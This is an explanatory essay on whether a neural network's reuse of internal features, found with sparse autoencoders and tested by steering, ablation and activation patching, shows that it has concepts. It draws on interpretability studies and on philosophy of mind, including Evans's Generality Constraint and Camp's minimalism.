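# Does the reuse of internal features show that a neural network has concepts?

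## Features, concepts and the question about reuse

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers produced along the way to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. In large language models, they have found recurring patterns in these numbers, which they call features. Some features respond to the same thing whichever language the text is in, and in models that accept images, a few also respond to pictures of it. Other features supply information for several tasks. Researchers often call such features the network's concepts.

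That description is disputed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, credit a model with a basic form of conceptual understanding once it links many presentations of one thing to a single internal representation. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues instead that the features researchers recover "fall far short of human concepts", which have structure and hierarchy and combine into new ideas. The disagreement is partly about the evidence, because the tools that find features are unreliable in ways described below. But it is mainly about how much a concept requires, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

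### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed by training.

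*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass results to one another. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. The other layers, multi-layer perceptrons, work on one position at a time. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers. In large models the stream can have tens of thousands.

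Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so any later layer could in principle use it. The architecture therefore makes reuse easy but does not guarantee it, since a later layer responds to a pattern only if training has given it the weights to do so.

### A feature as a direction

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most researchers instead work with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that the property's strength corresponds to how far the activation extends along that direction. The dot product measures this distance by multiplying the matching numbers in the activation and the direction, then adding up the results.

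Suppose the stream held only two numbers. Let (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for bridges and (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it, the direction for French text. A French sentence about a bridge produces the activation (10, 5). The readings are:

- bridge: 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10
- French: 10 × 0.8 + 5 × (−0.6) = 5

An English sentence about the same bridge produces the activation (6, 8). Its bridge reading is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 and its French reading is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. The two activations look very different but have the same bridge reading. When researchers report that two languages share a feature, they are describing this kind of match, in thousands of dimensions instead of two.

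Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A third property would need a direction slanted relative to those two, such as (1, 0), which gives a reading of 10 on the French sentence even if the property is absent. Researchers call this interference, and they call representing more features than there are dimensions superposition. Beckmann and Queloz give two reasons why superposition can work despite interference. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and most properties are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are seldom present together.

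The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks encode some properties as directions, and the strong version is that they encode all properties this way. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find good support for the weak version and cite studies showing that the strong version is false for some models. So a feature is usually a direction, but it doesn't have to be.

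### How sparse autoencoders find features

A trained model comes with no list of its directions. To find candidates, researchers train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It has two steps, set out here in a simplified version of the notation in *LangFIR* (2026):

f = ReLU(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, b and c are fixed offsets that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry for each candidate feature, and each column of D is the direction that goes with one entry. The output x̂ is a sum of these directions, each scaled by its entry in f. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the autoencoder for using many entries at once, so the autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For example,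 *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used autoencoders with about 32,000 entries for GPT-2's stream of 768 numbers.

Someone then has to say what each entry tracks. The usual method is to collect the texts on which the entry is highest and guess what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. In one case they cite, people gave the same directions in BERT, an earlier language model, very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random features matched trained ones on several standard tests, including automatic labelling.

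Claims about reuse face a further problem because the method does not produce a fixed set of features. A larger dictionary may split a "cats" feature into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine coon cats. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports results that make that figure less worrying. The features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others have little effect individually and respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, and even they fall within regions of activation space that recur from run to run. Still, the claim that one feature serves two languages depends on how many features are counted, which depends partly on the dictionary. Evidence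 that a feature is shared is therefore more trustworthy if the result also holds with a different dictionary.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

A feature whose activation rises whenever bridges come up correlates with bridges, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's activation and seeing whether the output changes.

Steering means adding more of the direction. In the example above, adding ten units of the bridge direction to (10, 5) gives (16, 13), which doubles the bridge reading to 20 and leaves the French reading at 5. Ablation means removing the direction. Subtracting ten units gives (4, −3), with a bridge reading of 0 and a French reading still at 5. If the model then continues in French but no longer writes about the bridge, that is evidence that it was using the feature. The example also shows why such edits rarely affect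 only the intended feature, since the ablation lowers the reading along the slanted direction (1, 0) from 10 to 4.

Swapping, which researchers usually call activation patching, replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is", putting them into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Swapping isolates what differs between the two prompts, so it does not detect what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

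*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows in a small experiment that a feature can correlate strongly with an input even when the model makes little use of it. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. An autoencoder found features that responded very strongly to particular names. Ablating one of them cut the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 points from a normal 3.73. Ablating fifteen at once still left the model right on 98% of prompts. Among these features, the more selective ones tended to have less causal effect (correlation −0.56).

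The experiment tested one old model on one narrow task with sixteen names, and the high score after ablation does not prove that the features had no effect. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the same information may well have reached the output by other routes. Another of Munigety's results matters more for the question of reuse, because it indicates that a feature can be active in a new setting without having the same effect there. When prompts used new wording or unfamiliar names, the features could respond as before while their effect on the answer shrank considerably.

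Steering can show that a feature is able to drive behaviour, as it did for a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But pushing a feature's activation far beyond its normal range puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce.

### Vehicle, content and format

The word "feature" is itself confusing. Iwan Williams's post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network. But the same paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs.

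Philosophers standardly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what that state represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It is clearer to use "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for what the vehicle tracks.

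The distinction between a vehicle and its content matters for reuse. A model could represent bridges with one direction when it processes English and with an unrelated direction when it processes French. It would then have two vehicles with the same content, and no reuse. A model could give good answers in both languages with either separate directions or a shared one, so behaviour alone does not show which it has.

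A representation also has a format, which is how its parts are organised to carry its content. A map and a sentence can both convey that the church is north of the river. On the map, the distances between marks correspond to distances on the ground. In the sentence, separate words fill grammatical roles, so exchanging "church" and "river" produces the opposite claim. Format affects what a user can easily do with the representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the eye in *Use and usability*. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but it is so tangled that the brain has to rework the signals before a simple linear readout could recover it.

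For them, a format's usability depends mostly on how easily a later process can extract the information. A bridge feature does well by that standard, since a single dot product is enough to extract it. The dot product does not show whether the activations as a whole are organised like a sentence, a map or neither.

### What concepts are supposed to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts", a relatively uncontroversial description. Concepts help explain categorisation, among other things. Someone who recognises an animal as a bird can use what they already know about birds, such as that they may fly off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that concepts organise what people learn. Someone who learns that birds have feathers stores that fact with the concept and can use it the next time they see a bird.

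Inference also requires thoughts to share parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. She can infer this because the same representation of Cathy occurs in both beliefs. If she had one representation of Cathy for comparisons with taller people and a separate, unconnected one for comparisons with shorter people, she could hold both beliefs and never reach the conclusion. This need for shared parts is the main reason reuse looks like a mark of concepts. It also underlies Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, the principle that anyone who can think that one thing has a property can think the same of anything else they can think about.

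In the example, concepts are treated as mental representations, the default view in cognitive science. Some philosophers instead identify concepts with abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them, or with abstract objects, such as word meanings. On those views, an internal pattern could at most underlie a concept.

### Representing, being reusable and being a concept

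Discussions of features often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Most philosophers think a feature must do more than carry information to represent something. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few would say that it represents excitement in the way a thought does. Beckmann and Queloz similarly concede to the sceptic that any model that learns to predict data from a complex source will contain patterns that correlate with properties of that source. Many accounts therefore also require that the system use the state and that the state be capable of error. If a direction's function is to track bridges, its activation by a pier is an error. Training may give it such a function, because training preserves whatever improves prediction.

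*Is it redeployable?* A feature might represent something and yet work in only one kind of sentence or for only one task. Responding to many kinds of input also doesn't show that many processes use the feature. Baker and colleagues count a state's indifference to the form of the input as one way of being usable. A state that is the same whether a cat is seen or heard could serve a wide range of later processes, but only further tests can show whether it serves any of them.

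Even very wide reuse of a feature may not settle whether it is conceptual, as the sounds of speech suggest. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as belonging to different categories, and they apply those categories to thousands of words in many different voices. Yet according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing an /r/ does not require a representation of /r/ that can be used in deliberate thinking, so a listener may not have one.

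## Kinds of redeployment, and whether redeployment is enough for concepts

A representation can be reusable in different ways. Many different inputs can activate it, as thousands of different words can activate an English speaker's category for /r/. Many later processes can draw on it, or it can combine with other representations to form new thoughts. It may have any one of these properties without the others. An argument that a feature is a concept because the network reuses it therefore has to specify the kind of reuse, and each kind needs its own test.

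### Three ways to reuse a representation

Convergence occurs when different inputs, such as a word and a picture, activate the same feature. To test for it, researchers check that the feature activates strongly on inputs that differ in form but concern the same thing. They also need to test it on inputs that look similar but concern something else. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, a feature has sensitivity if it responds reliably to the right inputs, and specificity if it doesn't respond as strongly to others. If researchers don't check specificity, what they take to be a Golden Gate Bridge feature could be a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks.

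Multiple use means that one feature supplies information to several different downstream operations. To establish this, a researcher has to change the feature and look at the effect on several tasks, because measuring activations isn't enough. Suppose a model uses one feature for Paris when it names the city's country, river and language. Replacing that feature with the one for Rome should change France to Italy, the Seine to the Tiber and French to Italian. The researcher also has to check that answers unrelated to Paris stay the same, since general damage to the network can also change several answers at once.

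Recombination is a feature's capacity to combine with others to represent new states of affairs while making the same contribution each time. The test is to substitute one feature for another, ideally in combinations that were absent from the network's training. If a network represents that the dog is asleep, replacing its dog feature with its cat feature should make it represent that the cat is asleep, and whatever depends on "asleep" should not change. The test is harder to pass for relations, because the directions for dog, cat and biting have the same sum whether the dog bites the cat or the cat bites the dog. A network that represented the scene only by that sum would have all the right features active but could not distinguish the two cases.

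### Nine links or six

A toy case shows how convergence and multiple use can occur separately. A network has to answer what sound a dog makes, how many legs it has and what its young are called. The input can be the word "dog", the German word "Hund" or a photo of a dog. That makes nine pairs of input and question, and the right answers for every input are "woof", "four" and "puppy".

One design has a separate link for every pair of input and answer. The word "dog", the word "Hund" and the photo each have their own link to "woof", and their own links to the answers about legs and young. Another design has a single dog feature, with three links in from the inputs and three links out to the answers. Both networks give the same nine answers, so no quiz about dogs could distinguish them.

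A swap could distinguish the two designs. In the shared design, a researcher replaces the dog feature with the network's cat feature, and all three inputs then produce "miaow" and "kitten". The number of legs stays at four because cats also have four. To test whether the legs question uses the feature, the researcher can swap in the hen feature instead and check whether the answer changes to "two". The design with separate links has no dog feature to replace. The researcher can redirect the link from "Hund" to "woof" so that it leads to "miaow", but the other eight links work as before. To make the network treat all three inputs as cats, the researcher would have to redirect six links, three for the sound and three for the young.

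Two intermediate designs are possible. A network might have multiple use without convergence if it had one feature for each input, so that "Hund" had its own state, which was used to answer all three questions. It could instead have convergence without multiple use if it had one feature for each question, so that all three inputs activated one state that led only to "woof" and another that led only to "puppy".

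| Design | Links | What one change from dog to cat alters |
|---|---|---|
| A separate link for each pair | 9 | One answer, for one input |
| One feature for each input | 3 + 9 = 12 | The sound and the young, for one input |
| One feature for each question | 9 + 3 = 12 | One answer, for all three inputs |
| One shared feature | 3 + 3 = 6 | The sound and the young, for all three inputs |

"Dog", "Hund" and a photo of a dog can activate the same feature even in the design that has a separate feature for each question. To show that a network has the fully shared design, a researcher has to make the swap under each input and then ask more than one question.

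The table also shows a reason for sharing features that has nothing to do with thinking. With m forms of input and n questions, a network needs m × n links if they are separate and m + n if they run through a shared feature. For ten forms and twenty questions, that is 200 links against 30, and an eleventh form adds twenty links to the separate design but only one to the shared design. Many training procedures also include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If every link in the toy network has a weight of 1, the signal along each path is equally strong in both designs, but the penalty is proportional to 9 for separate links and 6 for shared ones. Training would therefore tend towards the shared feature simply because its penalty is smaller.

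Beckmann and Queloz describe a real network in which this kind of pressure mattered. A small transformer learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new problems correctly, using a compact procedure that covers every case. Across training runs, the networks made this transition only when weight decay, or something similar, favoured simple solutions.

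But large language models have plenty of capacity, and a shared route won't necessarily replace the separate ones just because it uses less of it. Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways in parallel to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely as answers, and the other starts from the name and makes basketball more likely. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model could easily have both a dog feature and several of the nine direct links, in which case swapping the feature would change the answers less than the toy case predicts.

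Systems without minds can also have a shared design. In a large hotel, smoke detectors on every floor trigger one signal, which rings the bells, releases the fire doors and sends the lifts to the ground floor. The signal has convergence and multiple use, for the same reasons of efficiency, but nobody thinks the alarm panel has a concept of fire.

### Reusing an operation

Much of the research on "reuse" in brains and networks concerns shared machinery, not shared representations, and is easily mistaken for evidence about concepts. A photocopier, for example, copies a recipe and a contract with the same glass, lamp and drum, but the two jobs have no representation in common.

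*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) reviews a family of theories in neuroscience on which evolution and development commonly put existing brain circuits to new uses, often without losing the old ones. On these theories, the same circuit may handle quite different contents in its different roles. A commentary published with the article, *Reuse (neural, bodily, and environmental) as a fundamental organizational principle* (2010), proposes that the more basic phenomenon is the reuse of models, which people keep in their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains. The reuse of models is more relevant to the question about concepts, because a model represents something, which a circuit need not do.

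The best-known early study of component reuse in language models is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). It compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first was the names task that Munigety later used, in which the answer is the unrepeated name. In the second, the prompt listed three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues traced which attention heads, the units that work side by side in an attention layer, mattered for each task.

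The model solved both tasks in much the same way. Some heads detected that a word had occurred before, and their signal influenced where later "mover" heads attended. The mover heads then copied a word from the prompt into the answer. The signal directed them away from the repeated name in the names task and towards the right colour in the colours task. Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

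They also made the colours circuit behave more like the names circuit by adjusting four heads in the middle layers. Accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the names task. This is good evidence of a general procedure for choosing among items in a list, but it isn't evidence of a shared representation of any of the items. The same mover head copies "Matthew" in one task and "blue" in the other, and it would be odd to say it has a concept that covers both.

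Later work makes even the shared procedure less certain. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five more recent models. When the units were attention heads and whole multi-layer perceptrons, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. So two tasks may share components because every task needs them. Each perceptron block also carries many features in superposition, so two tasks that use different features in the same block will appear to share it.

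With single neurons as the units, the result reversed. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered the score on that task by about 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit did, and sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons. These results are not good evidence against multiple use, because the six tasks have little subject matter in common, and there is no reason for one feature to serve both addition and the copying of colours. The only two tasks whose neurons overlapped noticeably were the easy and hard halves of the same science exam. A fair test of multiple use would hold the subject fixed and vary the question, as the toy case does.

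Shared answer formats create a similar problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial transfer between two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", but notes that the comparison can't show whether the tasks share a way of weighing evidence or a way of answering. It also warns against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

### Function vectors

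Some reusable internal states are harder to classify because they represent operations. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts made of examples, such as a series of words each followed by its opposite. To find the attention heads whose output carried the task, they scrambled the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what to do, then put back one head's average output from the intact prompts. They selected the heads that did most to restore the right answer, ten of them in GPT-J, and added up their average outputs to get a single vector for the task.

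Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the activations on prompts that contained no examples. On six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

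Unlike a mover head, which is a component of the network, a function vector is a state with something like a content, such as "give the opposite". It can also act on many words, and Todd and colleagues found that they could, to some extent, add vectors together to trigger more complex tasks, which is a limited form of recombination. But the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, and being able to trigger a procedure falls short of being able to represent that hot is the opposite of cold.

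The reuse of function vectors is also limited. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), they tend to be effective only when researchers take them from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, and the same procedure had not yet worked on Gemma 3 models. Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that mostly different attention heads produce the vector when a prompt states the task in words instead of showing examples. A model can therefore have two separate representations of the same task, just as a network without convergence would have two of the same bridge.

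Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found task representations that do converge. They identified heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose output, translated into vocabulary, describes the task. On "The capital city of Japan is", one such head produces words like "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Moving the heads' activations from either kind of prompt into the bare prompt "Japan:" had similar effects on the answer, but moving activations from a question about Japan's currency did not.

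The head that produces "cities" when the question is about capitals produces "companies" when the question is who makes a product. This head shows both kinds of reuse. It serves two tasks, which is reuse of machinery, and its "cities" output recurs across two ways of asking for a capital, which is reuse of a representation. Counting shared heads would have revealed only the reuse of machinery.

### The Generality Constraint

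Philosophers care more about recombination than about convergence or multiple use, largely because of Gareth Evans. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau 2011) examines what he wrote about that constraint in 1982. His official statement is that anyone who can think that a is F must have the resources to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. A footnote adds that they must also be able to think that b is F, that c is F, and so on.

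Someone who can think about three people and four properties, such as being tall, tired, kind and late, can have twelve thoughts that pair a person with a property. On Evans's view, they have three abilities to think of a person and four to think of a property, and each thought exercises one of each, so they don't acquire the thoughts one at a time. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy network, but the reuse is different. The network's dog feature connects many inputs to many answers, whereas each of Evans's abilities is part of many thoughts.

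How demanding the Constraint is depends on details that Evans left open. Clapp and Duhau sort them into three:

- What does being able to have the thought amount to? It could mean having it in realistic circumstances, or only in principle.
- What does it take to entertain a thought? It may require knowing what would make the thought true, or only recognising it as well formed.
- Which new combinations count, and how many of them must the thinker manage?

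Evans restricted the combinations to those in which the property suits the subject, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the Constraint might be an "ideal" that actual thought only approximates. Without a concession like this, even people fail the Constraint. In an example Clapp and Duhau adapt from John Searle, most of us know what it would be for Obama to have passed the health care bill, but not what it would be for the health care bill to have passed Obama. The Constraint is implausible if read strictly on all three points and trivial if read loosely on all three. *The generality of particular thought* also objects to the arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one.

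The same choices arise for a network. A researcher who reports that a model "can" combine two features might mean that ordinary prompts produce the combination, or that an intervention can force it. They might count the combination as entertained whenever both features are active together, or only if the model then answers correctly about the new state of affairs. These standards would give very different results for the same model.

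Evans offered the Constraint as a condition that anyone who has thoughts of the form *a is F* must meet. It doesn't follow that everything that meets the condition has such thoughts.

### Minimalism, dogs and bees

Some philosophers and many cognitive scientists nonetheless accept recombination as sufficient for having concepts. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2009) calls this view minimalism. On this view, a creature's cognitive abilities are conceptual if it can systematically recombine them, even if it has no language and can't reflect on its reasons.

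Camp's example is a dog that meets three other dogs. Suppose these are Rex, Bella and Max, and that the first dog can recognise each of them and can register that another dog is friendly, dangerous or carrying food. So far Rex has been friendly, Bella has been dangerous and Max has carried food. One day Bella turns up with food. The first dog has never met this combination, but it approaches for the food while staying wary of Bella. If it can do the same for the other pairings, it has nine responses without having had to learn each one separately.

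The minimalist's argument from this case has five premises:

1. A concept is a component that makes the same contribution to each of the thoughts it belongs to.
2. The dog can represent which individual has which property, including in pairings that are new to it.
3. The best explanation is that it has one ability for each individual and one for each property, and exercises them together.
4. These abilities are cognitive: they represent things for the dog itself, and guide what it does.
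5. An ability that meets these conditions needs nothing more to be a concept.

If all five premises are true, the dog has concepts of Bella and of danger. Only behaviour with new pairings can support the second premise, because a dog with nine separately trained reactions would behave the same way with the old ones. The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, and it is weaker when there are fewer pairings. Even a dog that copes with Bella's food might have learned separate responses to Bella and to food, and produce both at once. To show that it represents Bella as the one with the food, the dog would have to meet Bella and Max together and respond differently depending on which of them had the food.

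Peter Carruthers's honeybee example raises the question of how much recombination "systematically" requires. Clapp and Duhau report that a bee may be able to represent that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and also that the brood chamber is above it, but may be unable to represent that nectar is 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and they may be unable to combine the two kinds of spatial representation in one thought.

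Carruthers concludes that if having concepts required being able to form every combination of them, bees would have no concepts, and probably neither would most other animals. He therefore weakens the requirement to being able to form some of the combinations. Clapp and Duhau dispute the claim that bees would fail the stricter requirement. If the bee has two representational systems, each with its own rules for what can be combined, then "nectar north of the brood chamber" isn't a well-formed combination in either system, so the bee's inability to form it isn't a failure of generality.

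Clapp and Duhau's reply is fair for the bee, but it needs a limit. If any missing combination can count as evidence of a separate system, no creature could fail the test. Clapp and Duhau make a similar point against Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thought must have internal structure because it is systematic. A creature whose thoughts were like the entries in a phrase book would pass Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the test trivially, since its thoughts would have no parts to rearrange. So deciding where one system ends and another begins requires evidence other than the missing combinations, such as the bee's use of the sun in one place and of gravity in the other.

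The boundaries between systems are harder to draw in a language model. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, which suggests a single system. But a feature that exists only in early layers may not be available to processes in later ones, and a model may store what it learned about a subject from one form of text separately from what it learned from another.

### The abacus

An abacus is a good test of minimalism, because its settings recombine better than any animal's representations. On an abacus with three wires and nine beads on each, every wire can show any digit from 0 to 9, so thirty settings, ten per wire, produce a thousand numbers, with no combination missing. A bead on the tens wire adds ten whatever the other wires show. The abacus therefore meets a very strong version of the recombination requirement, but its beads are not concepts of numbers.

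This is why minimalism is defined in terms of *cognitive* abilities. The beads represent numbers for the person who reads them. When they show 70, the abacus does not act on that number, and if someone nudges a bead by accident, the person gets the wrong total. The dog, by contrast, acts on its own representation of Bella, and if it mistakes another dog for her, it bears the consequences itself.

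The added requirement excludes the abacus, but defining "cognitive" as "belonging to conceptual thought" would make the argument circular. The natural alternative is to use the conditions on representation described earlier, that the system itself uses the state and that the state has a function it can fail to perform. But a pocket calculator uses its own stored digits to work out the next ones, so a minimalist who wants to exclude calculators has to add either that the states must not get their content from the people who designed and read the device, or that they must guide a creature's interactions with its surroundings. The second addition would also exclude many language models.

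### Features as analogues of concepts

Beckmann and Queloz reach a conclusion about language models that resembles minimalism, but they argue for it differently. They start from understanding, which they see as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects the many manifestations of one thing or property. State-of-the-world understanding connects things and properties into facts. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as in the network that learned modular addition.

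Conceptual understanding is the basic kind, and features provide it. A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge or describe it as San Francisco's most famous landmark, in any of hundreds of languages. A model that predicts text well has to treat all of these as being about the same thing. Ruth Millikan calls this "same-tracking", and Beckmann and Queloz regard it as a core function of concepts. A feature that responds to the bridge across descriptions, languages and images performs that function, so they call it a functional analogue of a concept.

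Besides convergence, they require a feature to be specific and to play a causal role in what the model does. As evidence of a causal role, they cite the steering of the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. This is a poor test of multiple use, because a model that brings every conversation back to the bridge isn't using the feature for different purposes. A more informative test would replace the feature with one for another bridge, then ask about the bridge's city, colour and opening date.

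Their account of recall is closer to what multiple use requires. Once a feature is active, the multi-layer perceptrons can activate associated features. In their idealised example, the bridge feature leads to "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss", much as the dog feature has three links to other features. They connect this to an old philosophical view that having the concept of a bachelor requires grasping its links to being a man and being unmarried. On such a view, a feature's links to other features partly determine which concept it is the analogue of.

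This evidence supports only part of the minimalist's argument. Convergence shows that one internal state recurs when the same thing is presented in different forms. This partly supports the first premise, which requires a component that recurs in different *thoughts*. But "dog", "Hund" and a photo might all lead to the same bare representation of a dog, with nothing represented about it. Causal tests, including tests of multiple use, support the premise that the abilities are cognitive, because they show that the network itself uses the state. The two premises about new pairings and separate abilities need evidence of recombination, which convergence can't provide. The hotel's alarm signal is the same whichever floor triggers it, and it has three uses, but it can't take part in representing that the fire is small, next door or out.

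The best evidence of recombination in Beckmann and Queloz's survey is in its discussion of state-of-the-world understanding. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Its activations nevertheless represent each of the 64 squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The model still produced legal moves when its training data excluded every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games. When researchers changed only the representation of one disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

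This is nearly a clear example of substitution, since the square stays the same while its property changes, and the model still uses the rest of the board to work out the next move. It falls short because the researchers who found the simplest form of the board representation fitted three directions to each square separately. Their success doesn't show that a single direction for "mine" serves all 64 squares, as Evans's picture of one ability for each property would require. The setting is also closed and tiny, and the model seems to rely less on the board representation towards the end of a game.

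The evidence is more mixed in full-sized language models. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit which processes the form of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms can override it when the content is odd. A model is more likely to accept the argument that all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, and therefore all apples are fruits, than an equally valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions. The parts are available to recombine, but what the model does with them depends on whether the result is plausible. People have the same weakness, and few would conclude that they lack the concepts. This is another reason to treat the Generality Constraint as an ideal for both people and networks.

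Better experiments on features would not settle the fifth premise, that redeployment is enough for concepts, because it is not a claim about any network's activations. Camp herself rejects it. The dog in her example may be able to represent Bella as dangerous only while Bella is in front of it, and Camp holds that a creature that can think something only when the right stimulus is present doesn't yet have the concepts involved.

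## Evidence that features are shared across languages, scripts and modalities

Researchers have run many experiments since 2021 on whether features are shared, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that a model uses the same features for many languages, or for words and pictures. Others report that writing a language in a different alphabet produces almost entirely different features. Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "shared" for several claims that need different evidence.

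Two features share a label if an observer would give the same description of what activates them. Two inputs share a direction if they both activate the same direction in activation space. That direction also has a shared causal role if the network uses it in the same way for both inputs, so that a researcher could copy its value from one input to the other and get the behaviour expected from what the direction represents. Features can share a label but have different directions, and a direction shared by two inputs can have a different causal role in each.

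### Spider-Man and the Golden Gate Bridge

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in the image network and compared some of them to cells in the human brain that respond to photos of a particular person, drawings of that person and the person's written name. One neuron in CLIP responded to photos of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider".

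CLIP's image network received the written word as an image, so the neuron shows that photos, drawings and lettering converge within that one network. It doesn't show that CLIP's text network represents spiders in the same way.

The response to lettering also made CLIP easy to fool. CLIP correctly labelled a photo of a Granny Smith apple with 85.6% confidence. When the researchers stuck a piece of paper labelled "iPod" to the apple, CLIP's confidence in "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1%, and its confidence in "iPod" was 99.7%. A person who reads that label thinks of an iPod but still recognizes the apple. Convergence can therefore go too far. If a thing and its name produce the same state, something else in the network has to record which of them was present, and CLIP's answer in this case did not reflect the difference.

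The best-known example in a language model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test how specific the feature was, they had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the texts that activated it matched the description "the Golden Gate Bridge". Nearly all the texts that activated it strongly got the top grade, while those that activated it weakly were less exclusively about the bridge.

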